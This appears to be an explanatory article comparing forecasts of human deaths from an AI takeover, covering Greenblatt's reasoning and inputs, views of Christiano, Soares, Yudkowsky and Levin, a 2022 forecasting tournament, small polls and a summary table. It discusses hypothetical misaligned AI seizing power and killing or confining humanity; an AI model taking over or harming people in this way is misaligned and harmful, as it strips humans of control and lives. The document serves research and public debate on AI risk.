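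In the same reply, he estimated a 35 per cent chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons and a 75 per cent chance of sufficient trade. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, close to the 85 per cent in his notes. But he agreed that they are correlated, and the 75 per cent assumes that the AI cares about such trades. If there were only a 70 per cent chance that it did, the combined figure would fall to about 69 per cent. Elsewhere in the thread, he put the chance that an AI would be kind enough to want humans alive at roughly 50 per cent, about 15 percentage points above his 35 per cent estimate for the same thing.

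### How much depends on a single input

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also appeared on Redwood Research's blog, where one reader accepted the general argument but gave no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care even a little. The reader put about 1 per cent on the AI's own preferences, 1 per cent on trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5 to 10 per cent on trade with aliens. If Greenblatt's first step uses the reader's overall estimate, the chance that a small motive saves people falls from 68 per cent to between 8 and 12 per cent, and extinction becomes by far the most likely result of a takeover.

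Christiano disagreed with estimates this low. He told Soares he could see the chance that an AI would care a bit going down to 50 per cent, but not to 10.

On the second input, another of Greenblatt's readers gave about a 50 per cent chance that an AI would end up pursuing only its strongest motive. If so, a small motive to save people would fail at least half the time, and the 68 per cent would fall to 43 per cent or less.

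### What other people expect from a takeover

Christiano thought it about 50 per cent likely that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. "Billions" could mean two billion deaths, which would leave three quarters of humanity alive, or eight billion, which would leave almost nobody, so his estimate is little help in judging how likely a small surviving population is.

Soares gave no number. He said he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting "a small future" on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or perhaps even around a star. He had not tried hard to work out which of these was more likely than oblivion, because he cared much more about what happened to the rest of the universe. Greenblatt seemed to give more than a 50 per cent chance to an AI selling copies of humans to aliens, but Soares was sceptical and considered this a rather specific outcome.

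Yudkowsky has spoken with more certainty. A commenter on Soares's post said Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that we would almost certainly all be killed. MIRI said in its 2024 communications strategy that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent misaligned systems from destroying humanity. Neither statement includes a separate probability that a few people would survive.

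In a related discussion, a participant involved in MIRI's public messaging said they would not be comfortable saying that AI was going to kill everyone if they thought there was even a 10 per cent chance of the kind of small future Soares described. They thought it incredibly unlikely that an AI would keep a few flourishing humans forever, and doubted that Soares or Yudkowsky would give it a double-digit probability. Another participant, also guessing at their views, doubted that Soares and Yudkowsky were even 75 per cent confident that a takeover would kill literally everyone.

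In 2026, Levin gave a 29 per cent chance of either extinction or a tiny fraction of humans living in zoo-like conditions. He gave 8 per cent to a superintelligence killing between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to it killing fewer than 1 per cent. Unlike Greenblatt's, these figures do not assume a takeover. If one happens, Levin puts the expected share of people killed at about 89 per cent.

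He does not show how he got from one set of figures to the other, but the 89 per cent fits if only the first two categories involve a takeover and about half of humanity dies in the second:

(29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 0.89

On this reading, about 78 per cent of takeovers would lead to extinction or a tiny surviving population. The reading also leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt considers possible. Levin gives a single figure of 29 per cent for extinction and the zoo together, so it could be almost entirely one or the other.

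### A tournament and some polls

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the largest forecasting exercise, a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants included experts on various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the median AI expert gave 3 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent.

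Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that these forecasts defined "extinction" as a human population below 5,000. Forecasters would therefore have to call it extinction if an AI kept 1,000 people in a space station, but not if it kept the 40,000 people Smith recommended for a starship, even though 99.9995 per cent of humanity would be gone. The blog's author suggests that participants may have considered AI the most likely cause of literal extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

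*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, describes remnant populations more explicitly but doesn't measure how likely people think they are. Its author asked people for the mildest outcome they would call "doom" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. The options included an AI keeping about 1,000 people in a space station forever, saving about 1,000 in a bunker so that they could later repopulate Earth, and freezing humans until the planet had recovered.

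In one poll of 21 people, about 80 per cent did not consider it doom if humans only lost power. In a separate poll of 12 people, the median estimate was a 15 per cent chance that AGI would cause mass loss of life. Both samples are far too small to generalise from.

One commenter objected that the outcomes with a few survivors were unstable, because people who were powerless, worthless and in the way would end up dead. The commenter therefore expected either extinction or a good future. The poll's author replied that humans tolerate many species that are slightly in their way, even though we drove our close competitors to extinction. The author also believed that Yudkowsky and Soares, because of trade, gave a decent chance to the station, the bunker or the freezing of humans, but could not find where they had said so. The participant involved in MIRI's messaging thought the opposite about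 their view.

A survey from February 2026 was less specific because it combined human extinction and humanity's permanent loss of power into one outcome. The 59 people who allowed the organisers to publish their answers gave a median chance of 25 per cent that this would happen before 2100. According to the December polls' author, a survey of thousands of AI experts also combined the two.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

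| Forecast | What it assumes | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023 | AI takeover | More than 99% die, but not everyone | About 17% |
| Greenblatt, 2023, as later edited | AI takeover | More than 99% die, perhaps everyone | About 20% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI takeover | Everyone dies | About 25% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Billions die | About 50% |
| Levin, 2026 | No takeover assumed | Extinction or a tiny zoo-like remnant | 29% |
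| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | No takeover assumed | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 by 2100 | 3% |
| December 2025 poll | AGI is built | Mass loss of life | 15% |
| February 2026 survey | No takeover assumed | Extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100 | 25% |

Someone who thought an AI takeover by 2100 was 12 per cent likely could accept both the tournament's 3 per cent and Greenblatt's 25 per cent, even though the first looks far more optimistic, because a quarter of 12 per cent is 3 per cent. If they thought a takeover was 50 per cent likely, the two figures would conflict, because a quarter of 50 per cent is 12.5 per cent. This comparison leaves out the different definitions of extinction and the possibility that people use AI to cause extinction without the AI taking over.

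The word "doom" adds to the confusion. One reader of Soares's post had assumed that nearly everyone in the debate thought extinction was more than 90 per cent likely if AI was misaligned. After seeing the comments, the reader no longer knew whether people's probabilities of doom referred to misaligned AI, the death of everyone or bad outcomes in general.

Only Greenblatt's 2023 figures separate a small surviving group from extinction, and even they do not distinguish people who survived by chance from people an AI chose to keep. None of these forecasts gives a probability for restarting humanity from stored material.

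### Do the numbers matter?

One of Greenblatt's readers never knew how seriously to take percentages like these, and doubted that anyone would admit, at a reasonable point, to knowing too little to give one. The tournament gives some reason for this doubt, since one participant recalled forecasters who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Greenblatt thought it unfortunate that LessWrong's moderators had featured his low-effort notes rather than something better.

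The percentages are estimates, not measurements like a death rate. The inputs Greenblatt wrote down are more useful than the final 25 per cent, because they show that his disagreement with the reader on Redwood's blog is almost entirely about whether an AI would care at all.

Greenblatt also thinks the exact figures should change few decisions. On most views, he says, people should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25 per cent of humanity or 90 per cent. Even if everyone survived, humans would have lost control of their future. Christiano similarly considered the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Levin agrees that his disagreement with Greenblatt should rarely affect what people do.

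In the December polls, the median respondent would find it unacceptable to develop AGI if the chance of doom were 1 per cent or more, although only five to seven people answered this question. Someone who applies that limit to extinction should oppose building AGI once the chance of a takeover reaches 4 per cent, if a takeover has a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it has a 90 per cent chance, they should oppose it at about 1.1 per cent. Choosing between Greenblatt's figure and a much more pessimistic one would therefore affect their decision only if they put the chance of a takeover between about 1.1 and 4 per cent.

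A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that the numbers also matter because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling people that death is nearly certain, if it isn't, could frighten them into supporting a cause they would otherwise care less about. The commenter compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone.

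Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, since his post was about an AI that did not care about people at all. He also doubted that most people, after thinking about it, would mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. But even if he is right, people need accurate information about their own chances of survival to decide. If someone thinks a takeover is 20 per cent likely, their risk of dying in one is about 10 per cent on Greenblatt's figures. If a takeover would kill 99 per cent of people, the risk is nearly 20 per cent.

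The chance that a small group survives hardly affects that risk. A 17 per cent chance that 1 per cent of humanity survived would add less than a fifth of a percentage point to an average person's chance of living through a takeover. The same 17 per cent would matter much more to someone who cares mainly about whether humanity continues. In Greenblatt's original 2023 figures, it is the difference between a 50 and a 33 per cent chance of extinction.
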